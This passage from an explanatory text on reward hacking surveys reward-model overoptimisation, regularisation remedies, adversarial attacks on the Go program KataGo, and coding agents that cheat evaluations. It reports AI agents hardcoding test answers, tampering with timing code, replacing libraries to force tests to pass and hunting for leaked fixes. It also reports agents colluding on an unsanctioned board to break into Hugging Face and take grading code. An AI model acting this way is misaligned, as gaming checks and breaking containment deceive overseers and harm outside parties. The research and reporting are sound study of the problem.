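P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r̃(x, y₁) − r̃(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% probability, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, which is −log of the probability that the model assigned to the preferred response. The loss is 0.05 if the preferred response scores 3 higher than the other and 3.05 if it scores 3 lower. Training directly constrains only the score differences between responses that somebody compared.

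In the policy update, the language model writes several responses to each prompt and the reward model scores them. Training makes each response more or less probable in proportion to how far its score is above or below the group's average. If four responses score 1, 1, 1 and 5, the average is 2, so the last response gets a weight of 3 and the others get −1 each. A single response with a very inaccurate score can therefore dominate an update.

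Developers can also replace the reward model with an AI judge, a language model instructed to grade or compare responses. The policy update stays the same. An AI judge is useful when a correct answer can take many forms that a simple rule would not recognise.

With the KL penalty, which discourages moving away from the starting model, developers instead maximise

average r̃(x, y) − λ·KL(π‖π₀),

where π is the policy, π₀ is the starting model and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x)·exp(r̃(x, y)/λ). Suppose two responses were equally likely at the start and one scores 2 points higher. With λ = 1 it becomes about 7 times as likely as the other, and with λ = 0.1 about 485 million times.

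### The overoptimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as training against a reward model continues. Because human judgements would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

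The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fitted the gold score:

choosing the best of n responses: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. For illustration, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 responses. It returns to zero when d = 5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 200 billion. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

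Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the starting model. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

The fall in the gold score rules out the simplest explanation, that the proxy equals the true reward plus random noise, with both following bell curves. If the two had equal variance, a response that scored 4 points above average on the proxy would on average be 2 points above average in true reward. The true reward would rise more slowly than the proxy, but it would never fall. As Gao and colleagues point out, the noise must have a different distribution or the proxy must have other kinds of error. A narrow peak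 of undeserved reward could explain the fall. But the true reward can also fall when both rewards are perfectly linear, as in the earlier example with three actions, so the curve alone doesn't show the shape of the error.

### What researchers have found since

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a reward model. Wang and colleagues report that the policy still degrades in a similar way once it has moved far from its starting point. They also report that retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows the decline, but that each round helps less than the one before.

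More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the true gain from M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K. In a simplified model where true rewards follow a bell curve, no method can gain more than

√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

standard deviations, where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The reason is that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and contain no information about the rest, and the best of 2M random draws from a bell curve isn't far above average. With p = 1, the data limit is 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000. Developers should therefore let the permitted divergence grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

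Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. Their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain with noise-free labels and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones. A plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxy's results about equally well. The team chose among or reweighted existing responses rather than training a policy, so the law still needs to be tested in reinforcement learning.

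Limiting the reward also helps. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and compared its responses with those of the starting model. Once the proxy reward passed a certain level, the trained model's win rate fell even as the reward kept rising. Capping the reward reduced the problem, as did a stronger KL penalty.

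Fu and colleagues replace the score with σ(r̃ − r̃_ref), where r̃_ref is the score of a reference response. Raising the score from 0 to 2 points above the reference then increases the reward by 0.38, but raising it from 4 to 6 points above increases the reward by only 0.016. The highest-scoring response doesn't change, so if it is an exploit, it still gets the highest reward, but the model has less incentive to reach it. Fu and colleagues write that hacking remains unavoidable if training goes on long enough, and that their method gives developers more time to stop training.

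A judge's accuracy on a fixed test is also a poor guide to how well it trains a policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained AI judges of creative writing with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, and others gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs at every size. But in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained by the verdict-only judges reached a higher peak score from a separate 32-billion-parameter reference judge. The difference exceeded statistical noise in five of the eight settings.

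The reference judge was a verdict-only model from the same family. When a different judge compared 80 pairs of outputs, it preferred the verdict-only side in 42, which is inconclusive. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. A comparison among reasoning judges avoids the difference in training methods. A judge with 79.2% accuracy partway through training produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3%, though the same reference judge rated both policies.

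If overall accuracy doesn't predict the outcome, the location and shape of the errors may matter more. Raychev and colleagues found that, in one setting, 94% of the stories from the verdict-only judge's best policy began with the same line. This looks more like a broad region than a narrow peak, because the same opening earns high scores on many different prompts, but nobody measured how the score changes when the line is edited.

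### A planted bonus for "Nietzsche"

The blog post *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF* explains the intuition behind the sharp-maximum hypothesis. Using a few particular words more often shouldn't make a text radically better, so if such a small change to a policy raises its reward dramatically, the reward is probably wrong.

To test a remedy, the experimenter trained small agents made from GPT-2 to continue the prompt "Of the existential philosophers,". The reward was a sentiment score, normally between −0.5 and 0.5, but any text containing the word "Nietzsche" earned 1.0. Fifty agents had ordinary training. Another fifty were trained with an algorithm that estimates the advantage of the most probable next token at each position, meaning how much more reward it brings than a token drawn at random from the policy. The algorithm makes the token more likely, as usual, if this advantage is small,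 but less likely if it is far above normal.

The ordinary agents used the word in 85% of their texts and the modified agents in 26%. The modified agents stayed below a reward of 0.5 for most of training but began to exploit the bonus near the end. The two groups' sentiment scores, excluding the bonus, didn't differ significantly. The modification therefore didn't measurably reduce quality, but by this measure the exploit hadn't reduced it either, because the sentiment score didn't penalise repetition.

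The experiment shows that the algorithm can suppress a known kind of peak, but the experimenter built that peak into the reward, so the result isn't evidence that real reward models have such peaks. One commenter under the post objected that the test suited the algorithm unusually well, with only one forbidden word and a penalty that acts on one token at a time.

The experimenter then tested whether hacking agents also sit on peaks over their parameters, by taking ten ordinary agents, finding the direction in which the training objective curved most, moving the weights along it and recording how the objective changed. These agents had a different reward, which added 1.0 for every occurrence of "Nietzsche" with no upper limit, and those that learned to exploit it wrote the word incessantly. The comparison agents had no bonus to exploit.

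The curvature close to the final weights was much the same in hacking and non-hacking agents. Larger changes to the weights showed the hacking agents on something like a mountain and the others on smaller hills. The contrast was strongest when only the last layer changed, with the objective staying almost level for the non-hacking agents but dropping steeply to one side for the hacking ones. The finding therefore depends on the size of the weight change and the layer changed. The unlimited reward also meant that the hacking agents' objective could fall further, and the post warns against comparing heights directly between runs.

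### From flat parameters to accurate rewards

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, turned the intuition into a mathematical argument. They argue that training that favours flat regions of parameter space leads to outputs whose score barely changes when the outputs shift slightly, and that this in turn leads to a proxy that predicts preferences accurately.

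The first step uses the known result from supervised learning that penalising the steepness of the objective tends to lead training to flat regions. Here a maximum counts as flat if no parameter change up to a certain size lowers the average proxy reward by more than a small amount h.

The second step connects parameters to outputs. Ackermann and colleagues assume that the policy's output is a point in a continuous space, made of an average output plus random noise. Changing the parameters moves the average output. If it can move a distance D in any direction while the reward falls by at most h, then the slope of the proxy at the average output is at most

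G = h/D + B·D/2 + B·z,

where B limits how quickly the slope itself can change and z is the average length of the noise. The first term is the slope that flatness allows. The other two allow for the slope changing over the distance D and over the spread of the noise.

A pair of outputs counts as sharp if they are within a distance δ of each other but their proxy scores differ by more than K. This requires a slope of more than K/δ. Since the slope starts at no more than G and changes at a rate of at most B, no sharp pair can occur within a distance

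r = (K/δ − G)/B

of the average output. At least one of the two outputs must be farther away, so the chance of drawing a sharp pair is at most twice the chance that the noise is longer than r.

For example, suppose the output is a single number, with h = 0.1, D = 0.5, B = 10, z = 0.5, K = 2 and δ = 0.1. Then G is 7.7, r is 1.23, and at most about 10% of all pairs are sharp. If the same change in parameters could lower the reward by 5 points instead of 0.1, r would fall to 0.25 and the formula would give a limit above 100%, which rules nothing out. Flat parameters also imply little if they barely affect the output, because D is then small and h/D is large.

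The third step turns sharp pairs into errors. If the true reward has a slope of at most L, and K is larger than Lδ, the excess loss of the proxy satisfies

loss(r̃) − loss(r*) ≥ 2·(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))²·P(S).

This table explains the terms and continues the example with L = 1.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| loss(r̃) − loss(r*) | How much higher the Bradley-Terry loss is with the proxy than with the true reward | At least 0.025 |
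| σ(Lδ) | The highest probability of winning that the true reward can give either response in a close pair | 0.525 |
| σ(K) | The lowest probability of winning that the proxy gives the higher-scoring response in a sharp pair | 0.881 |
| P(S) | The chance that two responses drawn from the policy form a sharp pair | 0.10 |

In each sharp pair, the true rewards are nearly equal but the proxy rewards clearly differ, so the preference probabilities they imply differ by at least 0.356. By a general inequality, the extra loss on each such pair is at least twice the square of this difference. Multiplying by the share of sharp pairs gives the total.

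The inequality proves that sharp pairs make a proxy inaccurate, but, as Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't prove that a proxy without sharp pairs is accurate. Flatness removes only one source of error. For example, a reward model that gives every response the same score has no sharp pairs, but it is useless.

The assumptions also fit language poorly. Language models choose from separate tokens, so there is no obvious distance between two responses. If the distance counts changed characters, the true reward isn't smooth, because changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance by meaning, for example with the model's internal representations. They concede that in a mathematics task the true reward may be zero for everything except one exact answer. For language models, the case for the method therefore depends on experiments.

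### Gradient regularisation

Some developers have stopped using the KL penalty for tasks where a simple rule checks the answer, because it slows learning. According to Ackermann and colleagues, these include the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, while the developers of Kimi K2 kept it. Gradient regularisation is meant as a replacement. It maximises

J(φ) − γ·‖∇J(φ)‖²,

where J(φ) is the average proxy reward with parameters φ, the gradient ∇J(φ) lists how fast J changes with each parameter, and ‖∇J(φ)‖, the gradient norm, is the overall steepness. The constant γ sets the strength of the penalty. On the tent in the previous section, the slope towards the false peak is 101 and the honest slope is 1, so the squared slope is about 10,000 times as large on the tent.

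Computing the penalty's effect exactly would require second derivatives. The method instead calculates the gradient, moves the parameters a tiny step along it, calculates the gradient again and compares the two. If the slope is getting steeper, the method makes a smaller update. In one experiment this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which matters little when generating the responses takes 7.4 seconds.

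Unlike the KL penalty, gradient regularisation lets the policy move any distance from its starting point along a gentle slope.

The table gives the results of training Qwen 2.5 models to follow general instructions. Each figure is the share of comparisons that the model won against a reference response.

| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
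| No regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularisation did best at every size, but the margin was clear only at the largest. GPT-4.1-Nano both supplied the comparisons for the reward model and judged the final responses, so the figures measure agreement with GPT-4.1-Nano, not with people.

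### When reference resets help

In a reference reset, the developer replaces the reference model in the KL penalty with the current policy every few hundred steps, so the policy can move further from the starting model. Ackermann and colleagues argue that this is an indirect form of gradient regularisation, because training for long enough between resets lets the policy settle into a flat region.

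If every stage reaches its best policy, k stages with a penalty of strength λ end at the same policy as one stage with strength λ/k. Ackermann and colleagues therefore tested whether resets help only by weakening the penalty. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, with a gold model as the source of true reward, resets gave higher gold scores than weaker penalties, whether the penalty was weak from the start or became weaker during training.

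On the same task, resets raised the share of summaries that beat the reference from 62.2% to 78.1% for a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, and from 68.5% to 76.4% for one with 2.8 billion. For a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, the share rose from 54.1% to 70.2%, but for one with 1.5 billion it fell slightly, from 82.5% to 82.0%. Resets also didn't improve on the plain KL penalty at the two larger sizes in the table above.

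The quality of the reward model may explain some of this variation. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the 1.5-billion-parameter instruction experiment from the beginning twice more, which gave them three reward models of different accuracy. Gradient regularisation did better than resets with the two less accurate models. With the most accurate one, resets did slightly better, at 42.4% to 40.2%. A more accurate reward model presumably has fewer errors to avoid, but three runs are too few to confirm the pattern.

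### Hacking an AI judge

The largest differences appeared when an AI judge graded mathematics. The policies trained on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, and the judge was a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. It received the problem, the correct solution and the policy's response, and scored the response's correctness from 1 to 5. Ackermann and colleagues then measured the policies' real accuracy on test problems. For comparison, they trained other policies with a simple rule that checked the final answer.

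| Method | Rule, 0.5 billion | Rule, 1.5 billion | AI judge, 0.5 billion | AI judge, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without regularisation, the larger policy ended up far worse than before training. The smaller policy learned to fill its responses with excess brackets and invented HTML tags, which raised the judge's score even though the judge had been given the correct solution. The smaller policy's real accuracy peaked early and then fell, so stopping training earlier would have preserved some of it.

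Gradient regularisation also improved the policies trained with the simple rule, by 4.1 points for the smaller model and 2.8 for the larger. That rule can't mark a wrong answer as correct, so some of the benefit must come from steadier training. The reward also included points for formatting, and without regularisation the smaller policy gained those points at the expense of accuracy. With the AI judge, regularisation added 20.3 points for the smaller model and 65.9 for the larger, much more than steadier training alone added with the simple rule.

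The advantage over the KL penalty is less certain. Ackermann and colleagues didn't tune the strength of either penalty for these experiments, so a better-chosen KL penalty might have narrowed the gap. For the smaller model, the figures are averages of three runs, and the gap is several times larger than the variation between runs. No measure of variation is available for the larger model.

### Gradient norm as a warning sign

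In the run with the smaller policy and no regularisation, the gradient norm rose as hacking began and true accuracy collapsed. This is useful because developers can measure the gradient norm during training without knowing the correct answers.

Ackermann and colleagues collected more detailed evidence on the summarisation task. To measure sharpness, they randomly changed the parameters of saved versions of the policy 32 times and recorded the largest fall in proxy reward. They also used the gold model to label pairs of new responses, and so measured the reward model's loss on the policy's current output. After each reference reset, the gradient norm jumped and then fell, and the sharpness and the loss fell with it. All three may just depend on the time since the last reset, so this pattern doesn't prove that sharpness causes the errors.

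Varying the strength of gradient regularisation is closer to a causal test. With stronger regularisation, the reward model's loss on the policy's responses was lower. In some runs the loss fell below its starting value, so the reward model was more accurate on the trained policy's responses than on the starting model's. Neither the KL penalty nor reference resets had this effect. The experiment used one model with 0.5 billion parameters.

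These measurements are of sharpness over the parameters, not over responses. Testing for sharpness over responses would require small edits to hacked responses, such as removing one stray bracket.

A low gradient norm isn't proof of safety either. The policy update depends on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, so the gradient is zero once a policy has learned an exploit so thoroughly that every response gets the top score. The gradient norm may therefore rise while the policy is learning the exploit and fall afterwards.

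### Sharp rewards for images

Researchers have tested the hypothesis more directly on image generators, because small changes to an image are easy to define. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) measures sharpness as the difference between an image's reward and the lowest reward of any image within a small distance of it. Kim and Sim trained the generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 against one reward model and used two others, PickScore and ImageReward, to estimate human preference.

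During training, sharper rewards correlated with lower estimated preference, at −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The measurements come from a single training run, so other changes during training could have contributed to these correlations.

Kim and Sim then trained generators on the lowest reward near each image instead of the image's own reward, and also made the generator's parameters robust to small changes. The method resembles adversarial training, but the reward model stays fixed and the generator has to find images whose scores stay high under attack. It raised all three scores in nearly every combination of generator and training method they tried. A study with 17 people supported the result, though Kim and Sim consider the study too small to be conclusive.

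Part of this improvement probably came from the smoother reward making optimisation work better, rather than from avoiding false peaks. With AlignProp, one of the training methods, the type of score used in training rose from 24.9 to 32.0. If the ordinary method had reached its score by climbing false peaks, avoiding them should have lowered that score. The result supports the hypothesis for images, where the reward's slope guides every pixel. Language models don't receive such guidance for each token, so their exploits may have a different shape.

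### Exploits on flat ground

Even if many exploits are sharp, a method that favours flat regions can lead to the flat ones. Ackermann and colleagues warn that if a proxy reward has wide maxima at wrong solutions, gradient regularisation could cause reward hacking and the gradient norm would be misleading. They didn't see this in their experiments and didn't know of any such proxy reward. The evaluator described earlier, which gives a fabricated proof the same score as a valid one, seems to be a candidate, since small changes to the fabricated proof would leave its score high.

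The methods for language models also have no steep place to detect when a reward simply rises with the length of an answer.

Commenters on *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF* raise a different objection, that a more capable agent can make the same exploit less fragile. One compares the exploit to landing a plane on an aircraft carrier. If the pilot needs ten seconds to react, a small mistake during the approach ends in a crash, so landing is a sharp policy and ejecting over the sea is safer. A pilot who reacts in a tenth of a second can correct the mistake, which makes landing robust.

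The "Nietzsche" reward illustrates how repetition could make a fragile exploit reliable without any change in the reward. Suppose an agent fails to write each intended mention of the word 10% of the time, independently of the others. It loses the bonus in 10% of its texts if it plans one mention, but in only 0.1% if it plans three, because one mention is enough to earn the bonus.

The experimenter replied that an agent that seizes control of its own reward would still be on a sharp peak, because if seizing control takes five exact actions, a policy that gets only four right earns far less. A commenter answered that strong pressure towards robust policies might produce an agent that seizes control of its reward and corrects its own errors.

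The experiments can't settle this disagreement because they don't show whether a model that can plan and recover from its mistakes would find exploits that survive small changes. The largest language model that Ackermann and colleagues trained had 3 billion parameters, and the exploits they describe, such as stray brackets and tags, are crude.

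## Unforeseen behaviour in game-playing and coding agents

An agent that acts over many steps can exploit more than the wording of a single response, because its actions can change the situation in which it is scored. When it finds an unintended solution, the fault may lie in the reward, the environment, or its learned policy.

### The boat that never finished

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a reinforcement learning agent trained to play the video game CoastRunners. The developers wanted it to finish a boat race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, but not for progress along the course. The developers had assumed that a high score would mean a good race.

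The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more on average than human players. The agent looked successful by score alone, and the problem became obvious only from the boat's behaviour.

The fault was in the reward, since the game worked as its makers intended and the agent did what earned points. The circling was an unforeseen maximum in Yudkowsky's sense. It may also have been a narrow peak, but OpenAI didn't report how much the score fell when the boat's timing was slightly off.

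Clark and Amodei suggested several remedies, including having agents imitate people, giving them human feedback, and inferring a "common sense" reward from many similar games. They warned that the last of these could fail too, because adversarial examples could give a reward function inferred by a neural network "unnatural" regions of high reward that match no reasonable goal in the real world. This is an early version of the sharp-corner idea for learned rewards. The reward in the boat race was the game's own score, not the output of a network, so the race isn't an example of this problem.

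### Superhuman Go programs that lose to amateurs' prey

The reward in Go is hard to fault because the rules decide who wins and the developers want the program to win. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns by playing against itself. Its network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses both to look ahead. Search is measured in visits, and more visits per move make the program stronger.

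Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program purely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network for its response to any position, but it had no access to the weights.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The team then blocked KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games.

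A new adversary, trained against the repaired program, found a different weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. This cyclic attack won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, which the team estimates is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% at 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

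The adversary is a poor Go player that amateurs can beat, and it wins against KataGo only because KataGo blunders. For most of a lost game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often fell only one move before it lost the ring.

KataGo had been public since 2019, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. After the search found the cyclic attack, a Go expert on the team learned it by studying the adversary's games. The expert then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer, and also won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones.

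By comparison, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026. The Chinese news site Guancha reports that he won the deciding game by avoiding fights and securing territory, and that few people in the field had expected him to win the match (*受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*, 2026).

The cyclic attack exploits a flaw in the learned policy and in the self-play that produced it. When both players share a blind spot, neither exploits it, so their games provide no training signal to correct it.

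The blind spot covers a broad set of positions, since the rings can vary in size, place and contents, and a person can learn the general idea. Like the errors on the concentric spheres, it was found only through a directed search. KataGo's internal response can still be sharp. When the team compared two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed or broke the ring, a few parts of one layer responded very differently.

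### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from cyclic positions. The original adversary won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023, which used only 32 visits. But after more training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) attacked later KataGo networks that had much more of this training, and tested two other defences. The first trained the network to beat the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved network, and repeated this for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks might judge groups of stones by a local rule that fails for large groups.

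| Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Training on cyclic positions, to December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| Training on cyclic positions, to December 2023 | New cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on cyclic positions, to May 2024 | Larger cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
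| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. All the other attacks in the table use a ring. To a person, the differences between the rings are subtle and don't make them harder to defend against. But a network that had learned to handle one kind often failed against the next.

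The defences increased the computing power needed for attacks and reliably stopped any attack the network had trained against. This suggests that training against a large enough variety of attacks might remove the remaining weaknesses. Finding enough attacks is difficult, because in the nine-round experiment they took 18 times as much computing power as the defence.

According to KataGo's training site, the project began using transformer networks for self-play in August 2026, and they are stronger and more efficient than the earlier networks. The site's updates don't mention cyclic attacks. Tseng and colleagues' results suggest that changing the type of network won't be enough to remove the weakness to these attacks. Researchers would have to train a new adversary against the new networks to show that the weakness is gone.

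### Agents that know what the user wanted

Unlike the boat agent, which had no concept of a race, language models can recognise the intended task, but some exploit the scoring anyway. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes models from several developers that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task. The models showed awareness that users didn't want this, and they disavowed cheating when asked.

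In one of METR's tasks, the agent had to write a fast program for a calculation on a graphics processor. The scoring code ran a slower reference program, then timed the agent's program and checked that the answers matched. OpenAI's o3 model wrote a program that copied the reference program's answer. It later also tampered with the time measurement, which let it choose its own score. A comment in its code called the first approach a "cheating route".

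The reward was a reasonable measure of what METR wanted. The flaws were in the environment, which gave the agent access to the answer and the clock, and in the policy, which used them. The blog post *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* collects such cases and quotes METR's finding that between 1% and 2% of o3's attempts at tasks from two test collections included some reward hacking.

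The post also describes special-casing, in which a model writes code that recognises the test and returns the expected result. Anthropic asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to speed up a program. The model made it seven times faster, but its further changes made some tests fail, so it wrote the expected values directly into the code. In a training run at OpenAI, a model had to make all the tests in a code repository pass. When it hit an error with a software library, it replaced the library with a dummy version, then did the same to 19 other files until the tests passed.

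Developers don't always notice unintended solutions. The Japanese company Sakana AI built an agent to speed up programs for graphics processors. One program the agent wrote did no calculation and reused memory in which the reference program had left the correct answer. Outside researchers discovered this only after Sakana had released the results.

According to the post, earlier agents usually found such exploits by accident while trying random actions, whereas recent models often reason about the evaluation. This difference isn't always visible in the result, since the program that reused the answer in memory would have passed the test whether or not the agent understood the trick.

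### How often coding agents cheat

Some benchmarks from 2026 report much higher rates than METR's 1% to 2%, partly because their tasks include an available shortcut. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven agents machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate of reward hacking, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 20.8%. Only two of the seven agents stayed below 50%. These figures don't measure how often agents cheat in everyday use.

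The reward hacking rate also depends on what counts as cheating. In one BaitBench task, the data contained no real pattern to learn. Agents frequently read the hidden test answers and used them to compare their models, but the judges were told not to count this if the submitted solution didn't benefit from the leak. The judges recorded reward hacking in only 16.3% of cases.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) shows how hard it can be to decide where the fault lies. One agent, assigned to write tests for a piece of software, downloaded the original test file from the internet, and the expected values from that file then appeared in its own work. Another agent had to calculate a hash, a long code that changes completely if the input changes slightly, and the user had disclosed the first six characters of the answer. The agent invented an unjustified constant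 that produced a hash beginning with those six characters. If they were hexadecimal digits, a random constant would match about once in 17 million tries.

Both of these count as reward hacking. In a third case, an agent wrote all seven tests the task asked for, and they passed, but it put them in a new file when the grading rules required an existing one. The benchmark's maintainers attributed this mismatch to the task description or the grader, not to the agent.

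Telling agents not to cheat has had mixed results. *BaitBench* found that prompts about valid methods didn't reliably reduce reward hacking. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, a small comparison of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, found that o3 cheated by far the most, often after being told not to. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the AI-risk nonprofit MIRI, gives cheating rates of 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods the task's designer probably intended. But audits cited in *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that prompts reduced cheating when they named the forbidden sources of answers.

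### Looking for answers that are not there

Many coding benchmarks reuse bugs that people have already fixed. The designers copy a public code repository, return it to the version just before the fix, and give the agent a description of the bug. Hidden tests then check the agent's repair. Returning to an old version doesn't delete the later ones, so the official fix may still be in the repository unless the designers clean it carefully.

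Gui tested agents in an environment that blocked the internet, contained no later versions of the code and let agents read files but not change them. The 20 tasks came from three large projects: the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Eight models from Chinese developers attempted each task three times.

Agents tried to find the official fix in 18 of the 20 tasks. They typically began by working honestly and searched for the fix when they got stuck. Some looked for later versions of the code, then searched the version-control system's internal storage, and finally searched the whole disk. The two exceptions were easy tasks, one to correct a badly formed email address and the other to add a label for a file type. More models tended to search for the fix on harder tasks.

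Gui doesn't report the share of runs with an attempt, but the tables for the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks show attempts in 42 of the 80 combinations of model and task, or about 53%. This count excludes one case in which the agent only inspected installed packages, a normal step for that task. Each combination covers three runs, so the share of individual runs with an attempt may be lower. The two MiniMax models made attempts on nine of the ten tasks, and Kimi K2.7 made none.

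One DeepSeek model wrote in its reasoning that this was "a benchmark setup" and that the fix might still be in the files, then searched one place after another. A GLM model recalled that the original project had fixed the bug and tried to download the fix. When its attempts failed, it solved the problem by analysing the code.

Gui calls this a learned shortcut. On this view, the models were trained in environments that leaked the answer, where searching for it worked, and they kept searching in an environment where it couldn't work. Different models used similar commands, which fits this explanation. But Gui didn't observe how any of the models were trained, so the origin of the behaviour is an inference.

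Looking for an existing fix could also be ordinary resourcefulness, since software engineers often check whether a bug has already been fixed. Gui partly allows for this by counting routine browsing of the repository's history as honest work. Whether other searches are cheating depends on what the user wants. Someone who needs working software may be glad of the official fix, but someone testing the model's ability will not be.

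In a separate baseline run by Gui, Claude Opus 4.8 made no attempts beyond normal package inspection. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have this problem. That holds for this kind of shortcut but may not hold for others, since Claude Opus 4.6 had a high rate on *BaitBench*, which uses different shortcuts.

Leaked answers can make a model look more capable than it is. Gui cites an analysis by Cursor, the maker of a coding tool, which found that one leading model had retrieved the known fix in most of its successful solutions. Blocking access to the history and the internet lowered its score substantially.

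### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

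The agents' actions seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) that five agents also changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code on OpenAI's own research computers.

The evaluation was meant to measure hacking skills inside a closed environment. The environment was at fault for not containing the agents, as was the policy that led them to attack a real company. These two faults are enough to explain what happened without assuming an error in the scoring.

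The motive matters for predicting what such agents will do elsewhere, because a habit of finding out how the scoring works can help with any test, while a stolen answer helps with only one.

### Why such strategies spread

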